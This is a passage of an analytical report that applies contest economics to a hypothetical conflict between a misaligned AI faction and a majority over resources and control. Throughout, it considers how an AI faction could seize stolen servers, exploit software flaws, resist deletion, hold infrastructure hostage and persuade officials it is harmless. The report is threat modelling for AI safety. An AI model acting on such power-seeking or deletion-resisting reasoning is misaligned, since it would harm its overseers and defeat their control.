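(The formula and the table are calculations, not published results.) Securing three quarters of output only halves what the faction takes, because the majority responds to better security by fighting less. The faction then wins 20% of the exposed quarter, twice the share it wins of an unprotected economy. To hold the faction to its 1%, the majority would have to secure 99% of its output.

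Skaperdas and Vaidya present a model with the same tendency. Two equal parties share a fixed income, part of which is secure. If they divide the insecure part in proportion to their arms, each spends a quarter of that part on arming, so arming falls as the secure part grows.

Their formula allows a rough check against the real world. Skaperdas and Vaidya put world military spending in 2023 at about 2.3% of world GDP. If the world consisted of two equal parties that behaved as in the model, this figure would mean that only about 4.6% of income was open to capture. With that share open to capture, a 1% faction would take about 2.1%. This calculation is too rough to serve as an estimate. Official military budgets leave out police, private guards and computer security, and Skaperdas and Vaidya note that the budgets also omit some defence spending.

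A more basic difficulty is that, in the same model, arming also falls if the parties follow a norm of dividing the insecure income evenly or nearly evenly, whatever arms each has. Low military spending may therefore reflect restraint more than security, and a misaligned faction may not observe the norms that restrain states.

The calculation also assumes that security takes no resources and that the secure share of output is fixed. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that secure property takes a strong state and long investment, and that destroying security is probably easier than building it. In an economy that runs on shared software, one flaw in a widely used system could expose a large part of output at once. A faction would put much of its effort into finding such flaws, so the secure share would depend partly on the fighting itself.

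### Which assumptions suit AI

Computing power moves easily between production and fighting. A faction of AI systems could also put all its resources into fighting more easily than a human society, which has to feed its soldiers and their families while they fight. A faction on stolen servers pays no wages, and the servers' owners pay for the electricity. Even if it spent half its resources on upkeep, a 1% faction would still take about 7% at m = 1.

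It is less clear that a unit of effort should count equally on both sides. Lecture notes from Florida State University, *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, criticise a related model on this point. In that model, two nations fight over an outside resource of fixed value and end up equal however unequal their wealth. According to the notes, the model "virtually assumed" this result by making fighting skill independent of wealth. A majority with 99% of the computing power could probably train better models than the faction can, and it has time to test its defences. In the notes' formulas, if each unit of the majority's effort were four times as effective, the chance of winning would halve for a faction that put all its resources into fighting. But a faction made up of copies of the majority's best model would start with much the same skill.

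The same notes help with another doubtful assumption, that the majority cares only about its income. A majority that lost 10% of its output to thieves might tolerate the loss. But if p is instead the faction's chance of taking control of everything, a majority that devoted only 9% of its resources to the conflict would be accepting a 10% risk of losing everything in order to produce more in the meantime.

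Whether it would do so depends on the size of the prize. In the notes' model, each nation keeps whatever it does not spend on fighting, so the common pool plays no part. A nation whose resources are less than a quarter of the prize's value spends everything on fighting. If a faction with a share r of the combined resources does this, and the prize is worth b times those combined resources, its chance of winning is again a square root, sqrt(r/b), when m = 1 and skills are equal. For a faction with 1% of the resources, that is 10% when the prize equals the combined resources, 5% when it is four times as large and 2% when it is 25 times as large.

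When the prize is worth 100 times the combined resources, the majority also commits everything it has, and the faction's chance of winning is 1%, the same as its share of the resources. The chance stays at 1% for any larger prize because neither side has anything left to commit. (The formula for b was calculated from the notes' equations.) The notes call an outcome proportional to resources "scarcely paradoxical".

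The paradox therefore depends on the majority having more valuable uses for its resources than fighting. If the prize is the whole long-run future, a majority that understood the stakes would have little reason to hold back.

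## Unequal stakes and unequal costs of fighting

A prize as large as the long-run future is close to fixed, but the two sides may value it differently. Pecorino (2018), in *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes*, defines a side's *stake*, V, as its gain from victory plus its loss from defeat. A faction that would gain 60 units by winning and lose 40 if the majority won and deleted it has a stake of 100.

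### Effort follows the stake

In the ratio form with m = 1, one more unit of effort raises side 1's success by x2/(x1 + x2)² and costs one unit. Side 1 therefore stops adding effort when

V1 × x2 / (x1 + x2)² = 1

and side 2 stops when

V2 × x1 / (x1 + x2)² = 1

Both conditions can hold only if V1 × x2 = V2 × x1, which gives

x1/x2 = V1/V2 and p1 = V1 / (V1 + V2)

Total effort is V1 × V2 / (V1 + V2), and each side contributes in proportion to its stake. In the table, a side's net gain is its chance of winning times its stake, minus its effort.

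| Faction's stake | Majority's stake | Faction's effort | Majority's effort | Faction's chance | Faction's net gain | Majority's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 900 | 100 | 81 | 9 | 90% | 729 | 1 |
| 100 | 900 | 9 | 81 | 10% | 1 | 729 |

When the faction's stake rises from 100 to 900, the majority cuts its effort from 25 to 9, because it is now likely to lose and each unit of effort improves its chances only slightly. A side that is well ahead instead raises its effort when its opponent's stake grows. If the majority's stake is 900 and the faction's doubles from 100 to 200, the majority raises its effort from 81 to 134. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) describes the same pattern in a more general model. Neither side gives up completely when m = 1, but a side with a much smaller stake may do so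 when fighting is more decisive.

### Cheap fighting

Suppose that a unit of effort costs side 1 an amount c1 and side 2 an amount c2. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, solve this contest for any number of sides. With two sides, the result is

p1 = (V1/c1) / (V1/c1 + V2/c2)

The chance of winning depends only on each side's ratio of stake to cost, so halving a side's cost raises its chance as much as doubling its stake. In the last row of the table, the majority's stake is nine times the faction's. If the faction could fight at a ninth of the majority's cost per unit of effort, each side would produce 225 units of effort and have an even chance of winning. That effort would cost the faction 25 and the majority 225.

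Much of the cost of fighting is *opportunity cost*, the value the resources would have had in their best alternative use. A company that moves chips from paying work to hunting rogue agents loses the revenue from that work. A faction on stolen servers gives up almost nothing by fighting, because it has no customers and nothing else to run.

Opportunity costs also arise in the common-pool model, but their effect is weaker there. When the majority was four times as productive, the faction took two thirds of the pool. In a fixed-prize contest with equal stakes, where effort costs the majority four times as much, the faction puts in four times the majority's effort and wins 80% of the time. In the pool, the faction gives up more by fighting as its share grows, because it would have kept more of what it stops producing. With a fixed prize, each side bears the full cost of its effort whatever its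 chance of winning.

### When the budget runs out

Nothing so far has depended on how rich the sides are. Schroyen and Treich (2016) explain why in *The Power of Money*. In the basic model, wealth adds the same amount to a side's payoff whatever effort the side chooses, so if everyone's resources doubled and the stakes stayed the same, nobody would fight any harder. But in the common pool, efforts would double, because the resources also produce the prize.

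Wealth begins to matter when a side cannot afford the effort it would like to make. Suppose that the faction has a budget of B units, and that its stake is high enough for it to spend them all. Total effort is then sqrt(V2 × B), and the faction's chance of winning is sqrt(B/V2), the same square root that follows from the Florida State lecture notes. With a budget of 5 units for the faction and equal costs, the three cases become:

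| Faction's stake | Majority's stake | Faction's effort | Majority's effort | Faction's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 17.4 | 22.4% |
| 900 | 100 | 5 | 17.4 | 22.4% |
| 100 | 900 | 5 | 62.1 | 7.5% |

(Both tables are calculated from the equations, not taken from published results.) The faction's stake no longer appears in the formula. Against a majority with a stake of 100, the faction spends everything once its own stake exceeds about 29, and raising the stake further changes nothing. Similarly, a low opportunity cost makes the faction willing to use all its chips but doesn't give it more of them. Greater skill does improve the faction's chance of winning, which would double to 44.7% in the first row if each of its 5 units did the work of four.

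For a small faction, the outcome depends mainly on the majority's stake. If the two sides have 100 units of resources between them, a majority stake of 2,000 is enough to reduce the faction's chance of winning to 5%, which is its share of the resources.

### What each side has to lose

In a 2025 essay on when an AI system would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists four things the AI would weigh: how good its best alternative to going rogue is, how much it values success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and how much it dislikes failing. Its stake in a contest combines how much it values success and how much it dislikes failing. The value of its best alternative is the opportunity cost of starting a contest.

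In Carlsmith's framework, an AI's dislike of failure discourages it from going rogue, but once a contest has begun, the same dislike raises its stake and makes it fight harder. Suppose a faction would gain 100 by winning and lose 100 by losing, and it faces a majority with a stake of 900. Ignoring budgets, fighting is worth about −93 to the faction, so it would not start a fight if it could stay at zero by keeping quiet. If the majority will delete it whether or not it fights, conceding is worth −100, and fighting is slightly better. The threat of deletion therefore deters only an AI that expects to be safe if it behaves.

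A faction may also have a larger stake in an asset than its own use for it would justify. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues study contests in which the winner can sell the prize to the loser. Both sides then fight as if the prize were worth its resale price. Suppose that a faction could seize a power grid worth 100 to itself and 900 to the majority, and sell it back for 500. Each side would put in 125 units and have an even chance of winning. Without resale, the faction would put in 9 units and win 10% of the time. Resale would raise the faction's net gain from 1 to 125 and lower the majority's from 729 to 525. The majority would be better off if it could commit in advance never to buy the grid back, but once it had lost the grid, it would want to pay.

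In a fight over survival, the majority's stake is very large. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates what people would pay to avoid extinction. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they evaluate safety rules, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person. The calculation leaves out future generations.

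Jones's figures of $10 million per life and about $85,000 of GDP per person imply that a life is worth roughly 118 years of output. If both sides together can commit one year's output, the majority's stake is more than 100 times that total, which is enough for it to commit everything against a 1% faction. This calculation should not be taken literally, since the $10 million comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, and an economy cannot stop growing food. But the majority's stake would have to be far smaller before a 1% faction had anything like the 10% chance it has when both sides fight over a common pool. The paradox of power therefore disappears when the majority has that much to lose and knows it.

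### Why the majority may hold back

How much the majority spends depends on the stake it perceives. If it thinks there is only a one in nine chance that a hostile faction exists, it treats a loss of 900 as a loss of 100. If the faction is real and has a stake of 100, the majority then spends 25 units instead of 81, and without budget limits the faction's chance of winning is 50% instead of 10%. Some doubt is reasonable, because nobody has yet found such a faction. In Jones's baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk of extinction if that risk is 1% over ten years, and nothing if it is only 0.1%.

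The loss may also seem far away. Jones discounts the future at about 1% a year, which reduces a loss ten years ahead by only a tenth. A government that thinks mostly about the next election might discount at 20% a year, and would treat a loss of 900 in ten years as a loss of about 97 today. In Jones's model, a more distant danger is a reason to spread spending out, but not to spend less in total. With 20 years to prepare, the best level of spending falls to 10.2% of GDP a year, but the total rises to about two years' GDP, from 1.6 years' GDP over ten years at the baseline rate of spending.

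The costs of acting, by contrast, are immediate. If the majority suspects a widely used AI model, it may have to switch the model off in hospitals, banks and software companies before it knows whether the suspicion is right. This raises the majority's cost of effort, which has the same effect as a lower stake.

People sometimes accept large immediate costs to reduce a risk. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though by then people could see others dying. For AI, he concludes that society is "very likely underinvesting" in reducing the risk. The best rate of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, though it was zero in a third of them. His model has no opponent who responds to the spending, so these figures are evidence about the size of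 the majority's stake but not about how a contest would go.

### Leaving a way out

If a large stake makes an opponent fight hard, a side may benefit from making defeat less terrible for that opponent. Pecorino traces this idea to Sun Tzu's advice to leave an enemy a path of retreat. The opposite idea, which Pecorino takes from Thomas Schelling, is to burn the bridge behind one's own army so the enemy knows that army will fight to the end. Pecorino modelled both ideas by letting one side change, before the contest begins, how much it or its opponent would lose if defeated.

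Consider again the faction that would gain 100 and lose 100, against a majority with a stake of 900. Suppose that the majority promises to store the faction's systems safely instead of deleting them, and that this removes the faction's loss entirely. Its stake falls from 200 to 100. Without budget limits, the results (calculated from Pecorino's equations) are:

| | Deletion | Safe storage |
|---|---|---|
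| Faction's effort | 29.8 | 9 |
| Majority's effort | 133.9 | 81 |
| Faction's chance | 18.2% | 10% |
| Faction's expected payoff | −93.4 | 1 |
| Majority's net gain | 602.5 | 729 |

Both sides are better off. Pecorino proved that this holds whenever both sides still choose to fight and m is below 2.

Burning bridges also makes a side more likely to win, but it always lowers that side's payoff while the opponent keeps fighting, because defeat has become worse. Reading the table from right to left shows what would happen if the faction destroyed its own backups. The tactic can benefit the side that uses it only if it makes the opponent concede, which requires m to be above 1.

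The result holds only if the opponent knows about the way out and believes in it. The AI systems in a faction might doubt that the majority would keep its promise after winning, and Pecorino cites a reading of Sun Tzu in which the escape path is a trick and an ambush awaits the retreating army. Mercy must also not leave the victor worse off. If the stored systems could escape and fight again, the majority's victory would be worth less to it.

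Pecorino's model leaves out budget limits. If the faction had only 5 units to spend and the majority's stake were 900, the faction would spend all 5 whenever its own stake was above about 72. Safe storage lowers the faction's stake only to 100, so neither side would change its effort. The faction would lose less if defeated, but the majority would gain nothing.

Safe storage also achieves little if the faction's stake comes mostly from what it hopes to win. Mohseni considers AI systems with insatiable goals, for which extra resources become ever more valuable as the systems grow more capable. If victory were worth 1,000 to the faction instead of 100, removing a loss of 100 would lower its chance only from 55% to 52.6%, again without budget limits. An offer of a way out is most useful when the opponent is fighting mainly to survive. (Whether the two sides could agree on a settlement instead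 of fighting is a separate question.)

### Rich and poor contestants

Wealth can also affect effort long before a budget runs out, because an extra unit of money usually matters less to the rich than to the poor. Schroyen and Treich find two opposing effects. Wealth makes spending on a contest less painful, which encourages effort, but makes a prize of money less attractive, which discourages it. When the effort costs money and the prize is something else, such as prestige or an ideological cause, only the first effect applies, and the richer side fights harder. When the effort is physical or mental and the prize is money, the richer side fights less hard. When both are money, the two effects partly or wholly cancel out.

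A majority that spends its wealth to survive is in the first of these situations, so being rich should make it fight harder. Schroyen and Treich also describe a model by Skaperdas and Gan in which the loser dies. In that model, both effects of wealth work in the same direction, because a richer person values staying alive more. The effect of the majority's wealth would be less certain in a contest over stolen money.

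Risk aversion complicates this further. Effort resembles a bet, since a side gives up resources for certain to improve its chance of a prize. Schroyen and Treich cite earlier work by Treich in which risk-averse players exert less effort. If people become less risk-averse as they grow richer, as economists usually assume, this is another reason wealth raises effort.

An experiment with students in Britain supports the idea that wealth can reduce effort when the prize is money. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, had groups of three compete 25 times for a prize of 180 tokens. Each player had a budget of 90, 180 or 540 tokens per round. The standard model predicts a bid of 40 at every budget, but the average bids were 46, 70 and 46. When players with a budget of 180 also received a fixed payment that they could not bid, they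 bid less than those without it and about as much as those with 540, probably because players who already had plenty cared less about winning more. The experiment did not test a rich side against a poor one, since all three players in a group had the same budget.

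## How decisive fighting must be before the weaker side loses or gives up

The square-root advantage of a small faction is specific to m = 1. As m rises and fighting becomes more decisive, the faction may stop gaining share, stop fighting, or lose everything. These outcomes occur at different values of m, and in some models one or more of them never occurs.

### When a small faction stops gaining

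Take the common pool again, with a faction that puts all its resources, r, into fighting. The condition for the majority's best effort is the same as before, F2 = m × p1 × I, where p1 is the faction's share. Joint income, I, is now 1 − r − F2, so

m × p1 × (1 − r − F2) = F2

For a faction with 10 of the world's 100 units, the equation gives these results.

| m | Majority's effort | Faction's share | Faction's income | Majority's income |
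|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 | 31.6% | 21.6 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 16.6% | 11.2 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 10.0% | 6.9 | 62.3 |
| 4 | 19.2 | 6.8% | 4.8 | 66.0 |
| 10 | 14.8 | 2.0% | 1.5 | 73.7 |

This table and the next are calculations from Hirshleifer's equations, not published results. At m = 3, the faction gets 10% of the income, the same as its share of the resources. Above m = 3, the majority gets a larger share for less effort, because a modest lead is enough. At m = 4, the majority's 19 units of effort against the faction's 10 give it odds of almost 14 to 1.

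The faction's share never reaches zero, however large m is. The majority stops adding effort once the extra share of the pool it would gain is worth less than the output it would give up, and at that point the faction still holds some of the pool.

The break-even value of m depends on the faction's size and on whether one compares its share with its resources or its income with what it would earn in peace.

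| Faction's resources | Share falls below its resources when m exceeds | Income falls below its peacetime level when m exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

No faction loses share in this model unless m is at least about 3. Fighting is already quite decisive at that point, since a side with twice its opponent's effort wins eight times out of nine at m = 3. A faction with 40% of the resources still gets exactly half the income up to m = 4. As m rises, the 1% faction holds out so long because the majority arms only lightly against it.

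The faction also never stops fighting, because an unarmed side loses even what it produces. At m = 4, the faction with 10 units gets 4.8 by putting everything into fighting, and would get zero if it put everything into production. A high m can still leave it worse off than if the conflict had never started.

### When the weaker side starts staying out

With a fixed prize, a side that stays out at least saves its effort. Suppose both sides fight for certain, and side 1 has the smaller stake. In the ratio form, each side's best effort is m × p1 × p2 times its stake, so efforts are still in proportion to stakes, and side 1's net gain is

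V1 × p1 × (1 − m × p2)

This is negative once m × p2 exceeds 1, which happens when

m > 1 + (V1/V2)^m

If the stakes are equal, both sides fight for certain up to m = 2. That limit falls to 1.38 when one side's stake is twice the other's, 1.19 when it is four times, and 1.09 when it is nine times. So when the stakes are very unequal, fighting only has to be slightly more decisive than at m = 1 before the weaker side would rather not fight.

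But the weaker side cannot always stay out. If it did, the stronger side could win with a token effort, which the weaker side could easily beat by fighting. The weaker side therefore randomises between staying out and fighting. Ewerhart credits this solution to his own 2017 paper and one by Feng and Lu. For stakes of 100 and 400, the conditions for the best efforts give the following results, again calculated for this report.

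| m | How often the weaker side fights | Its effort when it fights | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's overall chance | Stronger side's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | 16 | 64 | 20% | 256 |
| 1.19 | always | 16.1 | 64.3 | 16.1% | 271 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 33.3 | 52.9 | 13.2% | 294 |
| 2 | 25% | 50 | 50 | 12.5% | 300 |

At m = 2, the weaker side stays out three times out of four, but when it does fight, it matches its opponent and has an even chance of winning. Its overall chance of winning has therefore fallen only from 20% to 12.5%.

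Making fighting more decisive than m = 2 does not change the average results. In an all-pay auction, where m is infinite and the higher effort always wins, the stronger side picks an effort at random between 0 and 100. The weaker side stays out 75% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range. It wins 12.5% of the time, and the stronger side nets 300, as at m = 2. The same averages hold for the values of m in between. Alcalde and Dahm published this "neutrality result" in 2010, and *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2024) cites it. Beyond m = 2, the weaker side's chance of winning is half the ratio of its stake to the stronger side's.

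All of this applies as long as the majority cannot predict whether a faction will attack, even if the faction does not decide at random. A period without attacks is then weak evidence that no faction exists, because a faction with a quarter of the majority's stake would hold off most of the time anyway.

A shortage of resources is a much worse handicap than a low stake when fighting is decisive. Suppose both sides have a stake of 400 but the faction can spend only 5 units. It wins 11.2% of the time at m = 1 and 3.4% at m = 2. In the all-pay auction its chance is less than one in ten thousand, because the majority can outspend it and almost always does. These figures are also calculations. The floor of half the ratio of the stakes applies only to a side that has the resources to match its opponent when it chooses to fight.

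### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

In the difference form, a side with a small enough stake gives up whatever its opponent does. One more unit of effort raises a side's success by at most k/4, and the gain is largest when the two sides' efforts are equal. If a side's stake is 4/k or less, that gain is never worth more than the unit of effort, so the side does best to exert none.

Hirshleifer gave two examples with k = 0.04, where the critical stake is 100. If both sides have a stake of 100, neither spends anything and each gets half of the prize, an outcome Hirshleifer called peace. If one stake is 400 and the other is 100, the side with the larger stake spends 65.8 units and gets 93.3% of the prize. The other side submits and gets 6.7%, which is worth 6.7 units to it and leaves it better off than resisting would.

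Hirshleifer left open what happens when both stakes are above the critical level and not too far apart. He knew that at least one side would have to randomise but did not work out how. Ewerhart did so in 2021, proving that the contest always has exactly one equilibrium, which takes one of four forms.

| Outcome | What the sides do | Condition | Example at k = 0.04 | Weaker side's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
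| Peace | Neither fights | Neither stake exceeds 4/k | 100 and 100 | 50% |
| Submission | Only the stronger side fights | Only one stake exceeds 4/k, or the larger one is big enough to deter the other side | 400 and 100 | 6.7% |
| Insurgency | The stronger side always fights, the weaker side sometimes | Both stakes exceed 4/k, and the larger is well ahead but not enough to deter | 400 and 150 | 18% |
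| War | Both randomise | Both stakes exceed 4/k, and neither is far ahead | 400 and 400 | 50% |

In the insurgency example, the stronger side commits 79 units every time. The weaker side does nothing 81% of the time and attacks with 112 units the other 19%. An attack succeeds 79% of the time. If the stronger side's stake grows, attacks become less frequent but no smaller. (The insurgency figures here and below are calculated from Ewerhart's formulas.)

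If the weaker side's stake is 150, the outcome is war when the stronger side's stake is below about 360, insurgency when it is between about 360 and 650, and submission when it is higher. Ewerhart describes several ways an insurgency can turn into war as the stronger side's stake falls. For example, the stronger side may start to doubt whether it needs to be active all the time, or be tempted to overspend. In either case, it becomes unpredictable too.

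A change in the cost of fighting can also move a conflict from one outcome to another, because a lower cost of effort again works like a larger stake. Ewerhart suggests the example of the fur trade in colonial North America, which made firearms affordable for Native Americans. Suppose that a faction with a stake of 100 is submitting to a majority with a stake of 400. If better tools for finding software flaws cut the faction's cost per unit of effort by a third, the effect is the same as raising its stake to 150. The faction then starts to attack, and its overall success rises from 6.7% to 18%. To make it submit again, the majority would have to make its own effort about 60% more effective.

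Ewerhart concludes that advances in weaponry start conflicts more often than they end them. He allows for exceptions, such as the atomic bomb, which on one view helped end the Second World War by making one side far stronger than the other.

Decisiveness has a less obvious effect. With stakes of 400 and 100, raising k gives:

| k | Outcome | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's success |
|---|---|---|---|
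| 0.01 | Peace | 0 | 50% |
| 0.02 | Submission | 88.1 | 14.6% |
| 0.04 | Submission | 65.8 | 6.7% |
| 0.065 | Insurgency | 56.2 | 10.9% |
| No limit | All-pay auction | 50 on average | 12.5% |

The weaker side does worst when the decisiveness of fighting, k, is in the middle of its range. It submits until k reaches about 0.06, where its success is down to 4.4%, and then does better because it starts to fight again. At k = 0.04, it would have to commit far more resources than its opponent to be fairly sure of winning. As k rises, a smaller advantage is enough, and a surprise attack becomes worthwhile. War replaces insurgency when k is roughly 0.07. (Apart from Hirshleifer's row for k = 0.04, these figures are calculated from the two authors' equations.) Ewerhart proved that as k grows without limit, the two sides' payoffs approach those of the all-pay auction.

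A small faction would probably not benefit from this recovery, because the attack at k = 0.065 takes 79 units and a faction with only 5 could not mount it. At k = 0.1, such a faction would still be submitting, and its success would have fallen to 2.6%.

Peace looks unlikely too if survival is at stake. If the majority's stake is 100 times the two sides' combined resources of 100 units, peace requires a k of 0.0004 or less. At a k of 0.0004, a side that committed all 100 units against an idle opponent would raise its chance of winning from 50% to only 51%. Peace in this model also gives each side half of the prize regardless of its resources, which would be a strange settlement between a faction with 5% of the world's computing power and everyone else.

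The four outcomes depend on details of the model, including the cost of effort and the type of luck. Hirshleifer noted that if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, both sides may fight at a steady level even in the difference form. Ewerhart found that in Che and Gale's straight-line formula, insurgency occurs only if the weaker side's stake has one exact value, so in practice it doesn't occur.

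Contests of persuasion work differently. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2015), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, study rivals who spend resources looking for evidence to persuade an audience such as a judge or voters. Each rival's chance of winning depends on the difference between their chances of finding good evidence. Extra spending brings diminishing returns from the first unit, so both rivals can stay in the contest. In the simplest version, each rival's best level of spending does not depend on the other's. When one rival has better evidence, the weaker one may even have more reason to spend. If a faction worked mainly by persuading officials that it was harmless, heavy spending by its opponents might not discourage it.

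### Estimates of m from real battles

A faction with 10% of the resources gains share if m is 2 and loses share if m is 4, but there is little evidence about which value is more realistic. In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) found very little research that estimates contest functions even for human warfare.

The most useful estimates come from Hwang's *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009). He fitted the ratio form to 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 188 engagements in the Second World War. The last three rows of the table are calculations that apply his estimates to the ratio form and the common pool, not his own results.

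| | Seventeenth century | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of m | 0.70 | 3.42 |
| Standard error | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Outcomes the model predicts correctly | 68% | 84% |
| Chance of winning with twice the opponent's effort | 62% | 91% |
| Income share of a faction with 10% of the resources | 39% | 8% |
| Income share of a faction with 1% of the resources | 16% | 1.1% |

If AI conflict resembled seventeenth-century battles, the paradox of power would be even stronger than at m = 1. If it resembled the Second World War, a small faction would roughly break even or lose a little. The estimate of m for that war is imprecise, though. The range within two standard errors is about 2.1 to 4.8, which includes the break-even values for all the factions from 1% to 25%. With a fixed prize, a side with a much smaller stake would stay out most of the time at any m in that range, because the whole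 range is above 2.

Some of the gap between the two estimates may come from measurement. For the seventeenth century, Hwang measured effort by the number of soldiers, which leaves out their training and equipment. Errors of this kind tend to make effort look less important than it is. For the Second World War, he had only the ratio of the two sides' "combat power", a broader measure from the military historian T. N. Dupuy. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the rise in m reflects modern weapons and how much reflects better measurement.

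Hwang could not test the difference form on the Second World War data because they contain only ratios. The ratio form clearly fits the seventeenth-century data better. It makes the observed results about 300,000 times as likely as the difference form does (a figure calculated from Hwang's log-likelihoods). Hwang also estimated a formula that includes both forms as special cases, with a parameter that is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang 2011), a later paper, uses battles from the same two periods to study how the technology of fighting affects arms spending and the willingness to settle.

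Evidence from a virtual world also favours a formula that depends on relative size. Mildenberger and Pietri (2018), in *How does size matter for military success*, analysed 19,229 battles that players fought there in January 2011, for which the software recorded the forces on each side. Of the four formulas they compared, the best fit was one in which success depends on the difference between the two forces relative to their size. Like the ratio form, it gives the same result when both forces grow tenfold. In basketball, however, Jia found that NBA results best fit a model with normally distributed luck, in which success depends on the difference in effort.

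Data may not be able to settle the question. Jia and colleagues report that the main formulas are almost impossible to tell apart in practice, and cite a survey which concluded that a proper statistical test would take an unrealistic amount of data. One problem with the estimates of m is that the result of a battle can influence the effort that historians record, since a winning army may hold back its reserves and a losing one may retreat. Another is that weapons change. Jia and Skaperdas cite a proposal to split the period since 1600 into seven eras of combat technology.

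Winning battles also depends on more than troop numbers. Jia and Skaperdas describe a study by Rotte and Schmidt of what helped attackers win. Better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points and higher morale by about 27, while a one-unit increase in the ratio of forces raised it by only about 5. Historians judged leadership and morale knowing who had won, which may have exaggerated the effect of leadership, although Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that the bias is not severe. If something similar is true of AI systems, computing power will be a poor measure of effort, and an estimate of m based on computing power alone will be too low.

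All these estimates describe contests between people. The closest equivalent for AI would come from a long series of exercises in which AI agents attack and defend computer networks, with the computing power on each side deliberately varied. The exercises would have to include very unequal matches, which historical data are least likely to contain. Commanders who are outnumbered 99 to 1 seldom choose to fight, so even a good estimate of m from past wars is weak evidence about a faction with 1% of the resources.

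## Whether a majority can copy what a minority does

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a well-known AI safety argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, reaches a conclusion about a small faction without estimating m. Christiano imagined a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. He assumed that for any strategy the AI used to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources would have a comparable strategy. It would bring them about as much *flexible influence*, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. The humans could then act as 99 blocs of 1% each. If every bloc copied the AI, all 100 groups would expect equal influence, and humans would end up with 99% of the total.

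In the common pool at m = 1, by contrast, a faction with 1% of the resources ends up with 10% of the income.

Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and his post discusses eleven ways it could fail. Wei Dai, who often writes about AI risk, suggested in the comments that the assumption is really a goal for researchers to try to achieve. Christiano agreed that the goal would benefit from a separate name.

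### From board games to coalitions

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument John Nash used in the 1940s about Hex, a board game that cannot end in a draw and in which an extra piece never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a piece anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have the winning strategy. The proof does not show what that strategy is. It also fails for chess, where having to move is sometimes a disadvantage.

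Christiano's version relies instead on a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a *unit-sum* game, the players' shares add up to one whatever they do. A game is *symmetric* if the shares depend only on which actions are played, not on who plays them. Taylor showed that in a symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition that knows the other side's strategy and has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. For a coalition with 99% of the players, k is 100.

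To prove this, Taylor divides the majority into k − 1 groups, each as large as the minority. Each group chooses its actions independently, with the same probabilities as the minority. By symmetry, every group expects the same share as the minority, so the minority can expect no more than 1/k.

The share of the total that a coalition can count on rises in steps as the coalition grows. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players cannot count on more than half. In other games a majority can get much more than its proportional share, and in one of Taylor's examples any majority can take almost everything.

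A small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the other way round. Taylor's proof allows for this, because the majority's members need to coordinate in secret only within groups the size of the minority. What copying means in practice is less clear. The best way to gain resources depends on where one starts, so Taylor suggests that a coalition would have to copy how the other side turns its circumstances into a plan. Inferring this method from an opponent's behaviour is an open problem. If a faction plans to break into the majority's servers, for instance, the majority can't do the same to itself, and the equivalent isn't obvious.

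### Ninety-nine blocs against one

In the common pool at m = 1, a 1% faction puts its single unit of resources into fighting. If each of the majority's 99 blocs did the same, the pool would be empty and the majority's 99% share would be worth nothing.

The majority therefore commits only 9 units and keeps an income of 81. It could commit 49 units and hold the faction to one unit of income, the amount the faction would have made in peace, but its own income would then fall to 49. So the majority can copy the faction but prefers a smaller share of a larger output.

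Taylor's theorem is correct for shares of the pool, which always add up to one, but it doesn't apply to incomes, because their total falls with every unit that goes into fighting. The majority can guarantee itself at most those 81 units of income, whatever the faction does. (These figures are calculations from Hirshleifer's equations, not published results.) The strategy-stealing argument limits the share that a faction can force the majority to lose, while the paradox of power concerns the share the majority will choose to lose when fighting would greatly reduce income.

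Christiano had a much larger prize in mind than a year's output. He argues in his post that what is achievable in the long run depends mostly on distant stars. Human decisions might change the date of space colonisation by decades, which is very little on an astronomical timescale. So apart from the risk of extinction, decisions made now mostly affect whose preferences count.

The long-run future is close to a fixed prize, and it is large enough for the majority to commit everything, which leaves a 1% faction with a 1% chance of winning. The two arguments therefore agree about a fight over the long-run future, provided the majority knows what the fight is about.

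They can still differ if m is not 1, because Christiano's argument treats the majority as 99 contestants and the two-sided ratio form treats it as one. If both sides commit everything, the faction's success is:

| m | Majority fights as one side | Majority fights as 99 separate blocs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% |

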